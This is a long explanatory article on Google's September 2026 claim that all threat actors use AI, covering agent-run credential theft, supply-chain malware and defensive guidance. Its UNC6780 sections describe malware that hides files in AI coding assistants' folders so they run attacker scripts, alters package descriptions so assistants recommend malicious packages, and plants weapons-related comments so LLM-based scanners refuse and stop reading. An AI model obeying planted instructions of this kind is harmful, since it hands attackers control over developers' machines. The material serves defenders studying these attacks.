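# Google's September 2026 warning that all threat actors use AI, and how defenders responded

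## What Google said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hacking groups, published a report on how attackers use artificial intelligence. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said in an accompanying press statement that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that "their operations have benefited". Several trade publications printed the sentence over the next few days.

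### Background

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out hostile activity against computer systems, whether for a state, for money or for influence. Google uses the term as a synonym for "attacker" in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, a short post from May 2026. A claim about "all threat actors" therefore covers both an intelligence service's hacking team and a lone seller of stolen passwords. GTIG gives some groups settled names, such as APT28 for a Russian state group, and assigns a UNC number to a cluster of activity that it has not yet tied to a known group. UNC6780, for example, is a criminal group, also called TeamPCP, that specialises in software supply chain attacks, in which it tampers with software that others install so that one compromise reaches many victims.

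Much of GTIG's evidence comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins for clients. For the September report, according to CyberInsider, GTIG combined Mandiant's investigations with its own tracking of groups and with activity that Google's defences had detected on its platforms. Those platforms include Gemini, Google's AI model, and hackers can reveal details of their operations when they use it. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how the Iranian state group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the server that controlled the group's malware. Google used both to disrupt the campaign. Google has no comparable view of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used.

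The report's central distinction is between asking a chatbot and running an AI agent. Someone who asks a chatbot reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers, probably from the China-based group APT41, who gave Gemini the introductory pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples, but still had to run the tools themselves.

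An AI agent is a model with a goal and a set of tools. It plans a step, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one, with little human direction. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) likewise distinguishes attackers who give a model objectives and access to tools from those who use each answer themselves. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave an early example, in which a suspected China-linked actor used agent software against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One system recorded what it learned about the target and used that record to choose its next tool, while another looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real. GTIG wrote that the model was no longer a "passive advisor" and had become "an active participant".

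### How the statement reached the public

Ravie Lakshmanan's *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), published in The Hacker News on the day of the release, attributes Hultquist's words to "a statement shared with The Hacker News". The same text appears in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors*. The Infosecurity article introduces it with "Commenting on the findings" and separates it from the passages credited to GTIG's report. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), time-stamped 8 a.m. Eastern on 8 September, paraphrases the remark, so Google evidently supplied it with the report rather than later as a reaction.

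These outlets all attribute the sentence to Hultquist personally. None quotes it from the September edition of Google's report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), which GTIG published under the group's name. The sentence is therefore best read as a senior analyst's judgment offered to reporters, not as a report finding supported by a case.

The warning also circulates as advice that "defenders should assume" attackers use AI, but this is a paraphrase. In *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, published by the trade site Cybersecurity Dive, Jones (2026) wrote that defenders should expect AI to potentially play some role in future attacks, and then quoted Hultquist. Jones's paraphrase hedges with "potentially" and concerns future attacks, whereas Hultquist was describing what attackers already do and said "we can" rather than "should". The practical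 implications are similar, but anyone testing the claim needs Hultquist's original wording.

### Two claims in one sentence

Hultquist made a claim about use and a claim about benefit, and they need different evidence.

The claim that all threat actors use AI opens with "we can assume". SiliconANGLE called it a "working assumption", which seems right. A security team has to decide how quickly its staff must react, and how convincing a fraudulent email might be, before it knows who will attack. If it prepares for an attacker with AI and meets one without, it has spent more than it needed to, but if it makes the opposite mistake, the intruder may be through the network before anyone has read the alert. Because the second mistake is so much worse, the assumption can be sensible even if a fair number of attackers do not use AI. But it is not a count, and Hultquist did not say how many groups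 GTIG had examined or what share of them it had caught using AI.

Taken literally, the claim that all threat actors use AI would be false if even one extortion crew worked without it. No number of case studies from GTIG could prove the claim, because each shows only that one more group uses AI. The summaries that open GTIG's three previous reports are more guarded, referring to state-backed groups, criminals and particular named actors, but not to all threat actors.

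The claim that "all" threat actors use AI is believable because it is qualified by "in some capacity". A group that had a chatbot translate one email would count. In May, Google had written that attackers most often use language models as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. On that reading, Hultquist was saying roughly that hackers, like most people who work at a computer, now use chatbots. This is of limited help to defenders, who would like to know whether an attacker is using AI to translate text or running an AI agent.

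The claim that "their operations have benefited" is much stronger than the claim that attackers use AI, because it compares their operations with how they would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. GTIG's own reports include attackers who used AI and gained little, or lost by it. TEMP.Zagros exposed its own server. UNC795, a China-based group, used Gemini several days a week, but Google reported that the model did not comply when the group sought prohibited capabilities. Propaganda operators had Gemini help with articles and images that GTIG never found in circulation.

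Many other cases suggest the opposite. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and had it create a persona or scenario likely to draw that person into conversation, work that would otherwise require someone with good English and some patience. The claim about benefit may well hold for most groups, but the published cases don't show that it holds for all of them.

Hultquist's sentence is also ambiguous. "We can assume" may apply to the whole sentence, in which case he was inviting people to presume that threat actors benefit from AI as well as use it, or the second half may be a separate statement of fact. SiliconANGLE took it the first way, which is the more cautious reading. On either reading, Hultquist didn't specify the benefit, which could range from saving an evening's work on a script to breaking into twice as many companies.

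### A faster adversary

Hultquist also said that GTIG shares the general concern about "the vulnerability problem", meaning the use of AI to find and exploit flaws in software. The most serious of these flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed when an attacker first uses them. In May, GTIG had reported on a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had built with AI. Hultquist said then, according to SecurityBrief UK, that there were probably many more for each one GTIG could trace. In September he said that software flaws were only one area of concern, and that AI would be "especially challenging as it is applied agentically, creating a scaled, faster adversary".

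Agents can increase both the speed and the scale of an attack. A human intruder has to read the output of each scan, correct the script if something failed, and run it again, and the work stops when that person sleeps. An agent reads the error and corrects the script without waiting for a person, and one person can run several agents at once. The techniques can be old. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers considered their main case significant for the operation's speed and independence, not for any new hacking method.

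Organisations keep many intruders out with established controls, which are security measures that predate AI attacks, such as patching, multi-factor login, limited permissions and monitoring. Once someone is inside, the organisation depends on containment, which means stopping the intrusion from spreading, for example by revoking credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) or isolating a machine. Containment is the difficult part for defenders because it usually involves people who must notice an alert, believe it and get permission to act. Hultquist predicted that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". The forecast is reasonable because attackers have an incentive to finish before defenders can respond, but the statement includes only one case to support it.

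Hultquist described that case as "a mass exploitation campaign in just six hours", while GTIG's report, as quoted by eSecurity Planet, called it "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign". Credential harvesting means collecting many credentials to use or sell, whereas mass exploitation normally means using a software flaw to break into a large number of systems. The two can overlap, and ITPro notes that the agents in this case managed a vulnerability scanning pipeline as well as the harvesting. But GTIG reported thousands of stolen credentials, not thousands of systems under the attackers' control. Hultquist's looser wording could also mislead readers of GTIG's May report, which used "mass exploitation event" for the attack that criminals were planning with the AI-built zero-day. Google may have stopped that attack before it began, but those readers could take Hultquist to mean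 that such an attack had now gone ahead.

Hultquist also said, in SiliconANGLE's paraphrase, that groups such as TeamPCP belong to a newer category because they attack the AI systems that companies are building into their operations, rather than only using AI themselves. Attacking AI systems is different from using AI to carry out attacks, so the theft of AI models or prompts is not in itself evidence that the thief's operations have benefited from AI.

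### How GTIG's judgment changed

Hultquist began with "At this point", which implies that the assumption would have been premature earlier. GTIG's reports support this. In January 2025, it found that attackers were using AI mainly to save effort on code and fraudulent emails. Google's *AI risk and resilience* reports that the state-backed groups in that analysis largely failed to get past Gemini's safeguards or achieve anything new in offence.

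In November 2025 Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". GTIG had found malicious programs that query a language model while they run, and APT28 had used one of them against Ukraine. The model wrote the commands, and the program executed them on the victim's machine. GTIG called such malware "still nascent", and some of the examples it found were experiments that could not yet compromise anyone. It also predicted that activity using AI would "increasingly become commonplace amongst threat actors", a milder claim than Hultquist made ten months later.

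The February 2026 report was in some ways less alarming. Google now called language models "essential tools" for government-backed groups, which used them for research, choosing targets and writing lures. But it had seen no state hackers or propaganda operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Attackers were showing interest in agents, but GTIG had no evidence that they were using agentic capabilities in the wild.

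In May Google described a move from nascent operations to "the industrial-scale application of generative models", and reported both the zero-day and the agent software aimed at the Japanese firm. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes GTIG as writing in September that attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions" (an LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots). GTIG said they were building "highly autonomous systems" that could make decisions without human oversight.

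In the September report, GTIG also described a limit to attackers' automation, but accounts of it differ. SiliconANGLE reports that GTIG had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that GTIG had not observed a pipeline that both discovers and exploits zero-days from end to end. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) also gives the narrower version, and adds that GTIG saw an incremental shift and no sudden jump. The narrower version is easier to reconcile with the six-hour case, in which agents ran much of the operation by themselves.

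GTIG assessed malware in November, the capabilities of state groups in February, and whole workflows in May and September, so its judgments can't be used to measure how much AI use grew between any two reports. They do show how quickly GTIG's view of agents changed, from no evidence of use in February to a campaign with thousands of stolen credentials in the second quarter.

Google published the next edition of its threat report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), on 16 November, ten weeks after Hultquist's statement. In the companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted its own AI security product as the defence.

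## The evidence in Google's report

GTIG's September report covers activity the group tracked in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. In one case, AI agents ran most of a completed attack. In the others, attackers used AI for particular tasks, stole it, or exploited their victims' AI tools.

### A credential harvest in under six hours

Google's strongest example is the campaign that Hultquist cited. Mandiant traced it to a suspected financially motivated actor who, SiliconANGLE reports, first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and written instructions for agents, creating a system of several agents that scanned for vulnerabilities and harvested credentials.

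The agents handled errors and changed their internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's cloud, so other organisations saw a legitimate address. The attacker gained that advantage through the original break-in, not through AI.

People did the rest, including choosing what to steal and supplying the instructions, which ITPro describes as preconfigured. The six hours may therefore leave out a good deal of human work. ITPro's opening sentence includes the cloud break-in in that time, but Infosecurity Magazine starts counting after it. Infosecurity Magazine is probably right, because GTIG's own sentence, quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, applies the figure only to planning, building and executing the harvest. That makes the feat slightly less impressive, though an attacker who has written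 such instructions once can reuse them.

The campaign yielded thousands of third-party credentials, which belonged to people or organisations other than the owner of the hijacked cloud. According to EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google identified neither the attacker nor the organisation, gave no exact count, and did not detail what happened to the credentials afterwards. The last omission matters most for judging the harm, because a stolen password may open a company's customer database or may already have expired.

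Only SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, also called UNC6780, and it is probably mistaken. Infosecurity Magazine describes the six-hour attacker separately from UNC6780, and EconoTimes reports that Google named no one. If SecurityWeek were right, the report's two most prominent criminal examples would come from a single group, and the evidence would cover fewer attackers than it seems to.

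Ordinary scripts have scanned the internet unattended for decades, so a few hours of fast scanning would not be remarkable on its own. But the agents also helped to plan and build the system and then repaired it while it ran, which would normally take a competent programmer at the keyboard throughout. GTIG concluded that AI let the attacker work at a scale more typical of larger and better-resourced groups. That is plausible, but it is an expert's comparison with other groups, not a measurement of how much AI contributed.

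### The Recon server

GTIG also found an exposed directory on a command-and-control server, a machine from which attackers direct their tools. The server hosted "Recon", a system for automated reconnaissance and managing stolen credentials. According to CyberInsider, the directory held instructions for agents, a file of accumulated knowledge, notes on vulnerability research and a memory component. These contents are consistent with an agent that retains what it learns between sessions.

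Shortly after GTIG identified the server, a working dashboard replaced the exposed directory. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the operators could use the dashboard to organise, validate and manage more than 23,800 harvested secrets, or credentials, in real time. These included API keys, which let a program use a cloud or AI service at the key owner's expense.

CyberInsider writes that GTIG discovered the server "separately", and Google did not link it to the six-hour campaign. The "thousands" reported for that campaign may therefore not refer to the 23,800 figure.

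The Recon figure is more precise, but less is known about the attack behind it. Mandiant reconstructed the six-hour campaign from an intrusion, whereas in the Recon case GTIG examined the attackers' store of secrets. The count doesn't show how many of the secrets agents had collected, how many the operators had bought or taken from older breaches, or how many still worked. The operators built a way to validate the secrets, which suggests they expected some to fail.

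In *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, Mitchell (2026) quotes GTIG as describing "a transition from passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". Mitchell doesn't specify the operation, but Infosecurity Magazine uses the phrase "offensive agentic harvesting" for Recon, so GTIG was probably writing about that server. An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords from the machine it infects, whereas a harvesting agent searches for places where it can get credentials. The change would be important, and the files on the server fit it, but they are better evidence of what the operators built than of what it did.

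### UNC6780 and the tools that programmers trust

Programmers build much of their software from code that other people have published. UNC6780 has carried out large-scale compromises on three services that distribute such code: PyPI (Python packages), npm (JavaScript packages), and Docker Hub (software bundled with everything it needs to run). SiliconANGLE reports that in March the group tampered with LiteLLM, a gateway that software uses to send requests to AI models.

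The group exploits people and systems that others already trust. It has taken over developers' accounts, published malicious copies of genuine packages and altered the automated processes that build software. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its malware steals tokens from those build systems, and the group uses the tokens to publish tampered packages that pass automated checks. Anyone who installs one of these packages may also lose credentials. The group sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion gangs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it sells AI credentials to other criminal groups.

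GTIG told The Hacker News that an early program, SANDCLOCK, appeared in March and April 2026 and stole cryptocurrency wallets as well as cloud and developer credentials. Its successor, DUSTMAKER, has been in use since April and focuses on credentials that can support extortion. GTIG said only DUSTMAKER had the features aimed at AI tools.

Those features exploit AI coding assistants. DUSTMAKER hides files in the assistants' project folders, where a developer is unlikely to notice them, and some of those files cause an assistant to run the attackers' scripts. Some samples also include text meant to disrupt AI systems that check code for malware. ITPro reports that UNC6780 altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that assistants would recommend malicious ones.

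GTIG thinks AI-assisted programming has made this easier. Companies have adopted language models quickly, and volunteers and firms have published many new open-source components to support them. Developers also write software faster with AI, which GTIG believes has likely made them check other people's packages less carefully. This explanation is reasonable, but GTIG presented it as likely, not as a measured effect.

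UNC6780 is probably the best-documented criminal group in the report, since anyone can inspect a tampered public package and GTIG could compare two generations of malware. But the case is weaker evidence that attackers use AI than it looks, because the group's members could turn their victims' assistants against them without asking a model for help themselves. SecurityWeek describes the group as one of many using AI as a "force multiplier", based partly on its own doubtful attribution of the six-hour campaign.

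The group may have more effect through its imitators than through its own attacks. SecurityWeek reports that two of its creations, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, are publicly available. Criminals can download and use them without AI, and GTIG expects that their release and apparent success "will likely spur adversary emulation".

### Stolen models and copied behaviour

Mandiant also worked on several extortion cases in which attackers stole AI assets (models, source code, prompts and related research) and threatened to publish them unless the victim paid. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment, in North America and Europe.

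In one healthcare case, the attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model. In another case, Mitchell reports, they stole source code, prompts, model scripts and credentials from a company that specialises in generating media with AI. Both thefts follow the usual pattern of data extortion, in which criminals copy the material the victim would least want published. That material now includes AI models on which firms have spent heavily.

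Google also described distillation, a way to copy a model without breaking into anything. Someone sends the model a very large number of prompts and uses the answers to train another model to behave like it. Google reported that coordinated distillation campaigns against its models now occur regularly. Some involved more than 100 million prompts, covering text, images, audio and video. The people behind them hid the source of the traffic with proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts.

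Google can observe distillation campaigns well because they run on its own service. But a rival developer that wants a cheaper model may also have reason to run one, and that developer would be very different from the extortion crews and spies in the rest of the report. Neither the thefts nor the distillation campaigns add much support to Hultquist's claim about AI use.

### AI at the victim's expense

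UNC6508 is a suspected China-linked group that has spent several years spying on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it targets proprietary AI research. GTIG also suspects it of running open-weight models inside cloud environments it had broken into, which would leave the victims paying for the computing.

ITPro presents it as certain that the group hosted a model in this way during an intrusion campaign against US medical facilities. The Hacker News and SiliconANGLE use the word "suspected", which is safer. The accounts don't establish what the group asked the models to do or whether the models helped.

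Even as a suspicion, the case matters for Hultquist's claim, because a group that runs its own model leaves no record with any AI company. Investigators would have to find the model on a victim's computers, as GTIG seems to have done here. Finding no sign that a careful espionage group uses AI is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't, though it isn't evidence of hidden use either. It is not known how many groups run their own models.

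Mandiant found a related intrusion in April. The attacker used a leaked access token to get into a victim's cloud, turned on AI services there and set up powerful processors at the victim's expense. Mitchell adds that the attacker asked for a higher limit on the expensive graphics chips that run large models. This is good evidence that the attacker wanted a lot of computing power for AI, but it doesn't show what for. One obvious use would have been to resell it.

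Stolen accounts meet the same demand on a smaller scale. Google reported that underground demand for credentials to Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin was rising sharply. Their average marketplace price more than doubled during the year. Some infostealer operators have responded by searching for coding assistants' configuration files, which may contain API keys in plain text.

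The price is the closest the report comes to a market-wide measure, and it covers buyers Google has never investigated. But it is hard to interpret. Prices can rise because more criminals want AI, because AI companies have become better at shutting stolen accounts, or because genuine subscriptions cost more. Some buyers may not be hackers, since a student or a small business might also want a cheap Claude account. Google found that demand had increased, so growing interest from criminals probably explains at least part of the rise, but the price doesn't measure what share of threat actors are buying.

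### State-linked groups

Google's cases involving governments are more numerous and mostly less dramatic. Google says the report covers misuse of Gemini and of tools from outside the company. The table draws on the accounts by Mitchell and SecurityWeek. Google has renamed many of the groups it tracks, so some of the names are new. In its new names, "Castle" marks a Chinese group, "Ion" an Iranian one and "Neptune" a North Korean one. Calanque Ion, for example, was previously called APT42.

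| Group | Linked to | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed espionage group | China | Designing an automated framework for probing networks |
| A second unnamed group | China | Trying to build an automated system for breaking in and for the work that follows |
| Basin Castle | China | Profiling targets, writing and translating lures, writing malware, fixing commands after a break-in |
| Ravine Castle | China | Gathering intelligence, developing attack capabilities, producing propaganda |
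| Calanque Ion | Iran | Finding email addresses, researching targets, translating lures |
| Midnight Neptune | North Korea | Supporting cryptocurrency theft at several stages |
| UNC5792 | Russia | Analysing Telegram channels for information of interest to Russian authorities |
| Unnamed influence operators | Iran | Creating false personas, drafting narratives that suit the state |

The first of these cases is the most ambitious and the clearest failure. The group used Gemini to design a framework for penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The framework's agent was meant to observe a target, reason about what to do next and carry out early tasks such as finding which services a computer offered to the network. According to SiliconANGLE, the group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the assets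 connected with the attempt. The case is evidence of what the group wanted to do, and it may try again with another company's model.

The second Chinese group asked several models to write exploit scripts and lures and to correct errors. This is still much how an ordinary programmer works, moving between chatbots and pasting in whatever failed. The group wanted to build an automated system, but Mitchell and SecurityWeek both describe the work as experimentation.

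Most of the remaining uses resembled ordinary office work. Calanque Ion's operators translated text and looked people up. Ravine Castle's operators researched how to strip identifying details from leaked data before passing it to journalists and social media influencers. Such work matters because awkward Hebrew or English may expose a spy in the first line of a message, and a chatbot removes that problem cheaply. But people in these groups still chose the targets, and an AI company that sees a request to translate an email usually can't tell whether the recipient believed it.

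Google made modest claims about AI's effect on influence operations, in which a government or its contractors try to sway public opinion under false identities. Operators had become more productive at translation, writing and building personas, but Mitchell reports that GTIG had not seen these gains produce a major leap in what their campaigns could do. Writing posts was perhaps never the main obstacle. Operators still have to persuade real people to read the posts, and producing more of them may not help.

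### What Google had not seen

GTIG had not observed anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. These bots would reply to people and hold conversations rather than only publish posts. Operators may still have tried, since GTIG's statement covers only successful use.

The other stated limit concerns fully autonomous attacks. The press gives two versions of it. The narrower one, in CyberInsider and Mitchell's IT Brief article, covers only zero-days. It is probably GTIG's, because a journalist shortening a technical sentence can easily drop a qualification, while two journalists are unlikely to have added the same one.

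Attackers had already carried out parts of such a zero-day pipeline separately, in the exploit that GTIG reported in May and in the six-hour campaign. They still had to join the parts, which is harder because an error in the first step spoils every later one. But defenders should not have expected this difficulty to hold attackers back for long.

The broader version in SiliconANGLE, which covers all fully autonomous attacks, may also have been true. A person broke into the cloud before the six-hour campaign, so that attack was not fully autonomous in the strictest sense. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that GTIG announced such an attack only in November. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) makes clear that the November attack exploited flaws that already had patches, so it exceeded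 the broader limit but not the one about zero-days.

### From these cases to "all threat actors"

The cases support Google's argument better together than individually. Some of the threat actors want money, some want secrets and some want to change opinions. Google links some to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and treats others as criminals without naming a country. Some belong to established state groups, while the six-hour attacker seems to have used agents to make up for a lack of resources.

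Threat actors also use AI at every stage of an attack. Basin Castle used it to profile targets, and Calanque Ion used it to prepare lures. In May, Google had reported that groups linked to China and North Korea were using AI to look for vulnerabilities. Basin Castle also used AI to write malware and fix commands that it ran after getting in, and the operators of Recon used it to build a system for sorting the proceeds. An attacker who has no use for AI at one stage will therefore probably find a use for it at another.

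The advice to defenders that Jones reported rests on the number of groups that have adopted AI. One can set the reasoning out in four steps:

1. GTIG has caught many groups using AI.
2. Those groups differ widely in motive, country, skill and method.
3. Other groups have similar access to AI and similar reasons to use it.
4. Therefore the other groups probably use it too.

GTIG observed the first two steps. The third is partly an observation, since anyone can open a chatbot and stolen accounts are also for sale. The fourth is the assumption, and Hultquist fairly presents it as one by saying "we can assume." Going from "probably" to "all" takes a further step.

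The loose phrase "in some capacity" makes Hultquist's claim more plausible, especially for large groups. Suppose that each member of a hacking group has a 30 per cent chance of using AI for work, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person in a group of *n* uses it is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is about 97 per cent for a group of ten and 30 per cent for someone working alone. The figures are invented, and colleagues in a real group influence one another, but larger groups should still be more likely to include someone who uses AI. Hultquist's claim is close to certain for a state intelligence unit with dozens of staff, and much less certain for one person who sells stolen passwords.

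Cost supports the third step more strongly for simple uses of AI than for large-scale ones. A chatbot that translates an email costs little or nothing, so very few attackers are priced out. Running many agents for hours costs more, and Google attributed the theft of accounts and computing power to the cost of premium models and large-scale computing. Attackers who steal their computing avoid much of that expense, but the low price of simple help doesn't show that every attacker is about to run a campaign like the six-hour one.

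Some attackers also have reasons not to use AI. A commercial AI company may read their prompts and report them, as happened to TEMP.Zagros. A group can avoid this by running an open-weight model, but it needs suitable hardware and someone who can set it up. Other criminals may already have a method that works. Someone who rents ransomware and buys working passwords has little need for a chatbot. Their suppliers may have used AI, but if that counts, the claim that all threat actors use AI becomes almost impossible to refute.

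The choice of cases also matters, because GTIG was writing about the misuse of AI and had no reason to describe break-ins that didn't involve it. The presence of AI in every incident therefore doesn't show how common such incidents are. Mandiant's ordinary caseload would be more informative, because its clients call for help when someone breaks in, whether or not the intruder used AI. Even there, investigators would miss some uses of AI. They can often recognise an agent from the instructions it leaves behind, but they can't tell whether a well-translated email was translated by AI or a person.

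## What Google advised defenders to do

Google's September report seems to have offered defenders little advice. Mitchell and Morris both summarise it in detail, Morris in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, and they describe only countermeasures that Google took itself. Some trade publications ended their articles with recommendations, which readers could easily take for Google's. eSecurity Planet suggested phishing-resistant login and central logging, and CyberInsider suggested rotating exposed secrets, but neither credited Google with the advice.

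Google published its practical guidance separately. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) has the most detailed list, which explains how to resist software supply chain attacks. It came out on 30 July 2026, almost six weeks before Hultquist's statement. The May edition of the AI Threat Tracker has a few suggestions, mostly for AI companies. Mandiant and GTIG published guidance on attacks by AI agents on 30 October, and the next tracker followed on 16 November. Most of the specific measures below come from the July list. Vanderlee and Carrera wrote it for tampered packages, so applying it to other attacks involves some inference.

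### Developer tools and packages

The packages that programmers install rely on other packages, so a company can end up with a tampered one that none of its programmers chose. In March 2026, according to Vanderlee and Carrera, the North Korean group Midnight Neptune got malicious code into axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. The bad versions stayed on npm for less than three hours. Axios averages about 1.8 million downloads in three hours, though many of those would have been older, clean versions. GTIG later supported affected customers in 13 countries.

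Google mainly advises companies to set their package managers, the programs that fetch packages, to ignore anything published in the past 24 hours. Within that time, someone has usually spotted a malicious version and had it removed. A company with this setting would not have installed the malicious version of axios. The delay works because tampering with open-source packages is what Vanderlee and Carrera call "noisy", meaning that many people can inspect the code and they tend to find the problem quickly. However, some older package managers ignore this setting without warning, so a team that hasn't updated its tools may wrongly think it is protected.

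A company that waits a day before installing any update also delays security fixes, leaving flaws open for longer. The agents in the attack that Google reported in November exploited flaws that already had patches. Someone therefore has to decide which fixes are urgent enough to install without the delay.

Waiting a day also does little against tampering that stays hidden for months. From June to December 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6688 controlled the hosting infrastructure that delivered updates for Notepad++, a text editor. GTIG considers attacks on a software maker's own code or update system rare, and most of the recent ones were espionage against a few chosen targets. The 24-hour rule is therefore still a good defence against the more common attacks.

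Vanderlee and Carrera also advise companies to turn off install scripts, the commands a package runs automatically when someone installs it, and to allow them only for named packages that need them. Attackers use these scripts to steal credentials from a programmer's machine before anyone has opened the package. Drawing up the list of allowed packages takes work, since some legitimate ones won't install properly without their scripts. Turning scripts off also doesn't stop malicious code in the body of a package, which runs as soon as a program uses it.

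In July 2026 three services that programmers use introduced similar protections of their own, which Vanderlee and Carrera list alongside Google's advice.

| Service | New rule | What it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages | Waits three days before proposing a new version | Fresh malicious versions that nobody has yet spotted |
| PyPI | Refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old | Adding malicious files to old versions that companies trust, as happened with LiteLLM |
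| npm, from version 12 | Turns install scripts off unless the project lists them | Theft of credentials during installation |

These defaults may protect more people than Google's guidance does. A firm with two programmers and no security team is unlikely to read a long post about package managers, but it will get the new defaults when it updates npm.

Google advises companies to fetch Python packages from a private, vetted collection instead of directly from PyPI. A company can then apply its own waiting period and checks to each package. But it has to run the collection, and the quality of the vetting depends on the person or program doing it.

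Companies also need to know what they have installed. A software bill of materials lists every component in a program, including those that other components brought in. When news of a bad package breaks, a company that keeps this list current can check within minutes whether it is affected. Tens of thousands of other packages depend on axios, so searching only the packages that a company's programmers chose would miss many copies. The list doesn't prevent a bad package from being installed, but it shortens the time between the announcement and the clean-up.

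The volunteers who maintain packages sometimes let the domain of their email address expire. An attacker can then buy the domain, receive the password-reset message and take over the package. Google suggests scanning all of a project's packages for maintainers with expired domains. The scan takes little effort, but a company that finds an expired domain can't renew it for the maintainer, so it has to contact them or stop using the package.

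Vanderlee and Carrera recommend checking digital signatures before installing updates, and using signed provenance records, which show where a package came from. These checks catch packages altered after they were built, but they can miss packages built on a hijacked system. Lojo (2026), in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*, reports that the packages UNC6780 publishes with tokens stolen by its DUSTMAKER malware carry valid signed records, because the records correctly identify the build system that the attacker has hijacked.

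The July guidance recommends isolating the build, which is a better defense against DUSTMAKER. A company can run each build on a fresh machine, block that machine's connections to unknown addresses, and destroy it afterwards. Malware then can't persist from one build to the next and has trouble sending out what it steals. Some risk remains, because a machine that publishes packages must be able to reach the place where it publishes them.

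AI assistants need protection too. In May Google described a partnership between OpenClaw, an AI agent that people extend with add-ons called skills, and VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. VirusTotal now analyses what the code does in every skill published in OpenClaw's marketplace, then approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks it. The partnership covers only that marketplace, and Google acknowledged that malicious skills are hard to tell from legitimate ones.

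Scanners that rely on language models can also miss malicious code because the model refuses to read it. DUSTMAKER's developers put comments about nuclear weapons and biological toxins at the top of some of its files. According to Lojo, Google thinks they wanted to trigger the model's safety rules so that it would stop reading before it reached the malicious code below. A company can reduce this risk by treating a refusal as suspicious.

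### Credentials

Google's advice on credentials is to use tokens that expire quickly, because a stolen token is useless once it expires. Many companies use tokens that last for months or never expire, because replacing them is a nuisance. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that automated systems use tokens that expire within minutes, and suggest a seven-day limit for programmers' personal tokens.

They also explain that a company's central login doesn't solve the problem because it checks a person's identity only when they create the token. After that, the token works from the command line without another check, so a thief who copies it doesn't need to log in.

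Tokens that last minutes instead of days make a large difference against a fast attacker. A token stolen at a random moment in its life will work, on average, for another half of its lifetime. For a seven-day token that is 84 hours, fourteen times as long as the six-hour credential harvest in Google's September report. The chance that the token expires within six hours of the theft is 6/168, or about 4 per cent. A 15-minute token would work for another seven and a half minutes on average.

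The seven-day limit does little against an agent that uses a credential as soon as it finds one. It works much better against the trade in stolen credentials, where days or weeks may pass between theft and use. Many of the secrets that Recon's operators stole would have been useless if the owners had followed this advice. Even very short-lived tokens don't stop DUSTMAKER, which takes them from a build machine while they are still valid.

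Vanderlee and Carrera suggest that programmers use hardware security keys, small devices they must have at hand to connect to the company's code. A remote attacker who copies a password still can't connect without the device. The company has to buy the keys, replace lost ones and find another method for automated jobs, which run with no one present to press the key's button. Google presents this as something to consider, perhaps because the switch would interrupt a lot of people's work.

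Multi-factor login remains worthwhile, but the zero-day that GTIG reported in May shows one way it can fail. The flaw let an attacker skip the second step of the login in a widely used administration tool. According to Google, the attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the flaw would have endangered only companies that relied on the second step to make up for leaked passwords.

Limited permissions reduce the damage when all of these measures fail. Someone who steals a token restricted to reading one project can read only that project. In large organisations, however, people often ask for access, wait for it, and eventually persuade an administrator to give them more than they need. Google therefore also recommends frequent audits of who has access to what.

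### Cloud computing capacity

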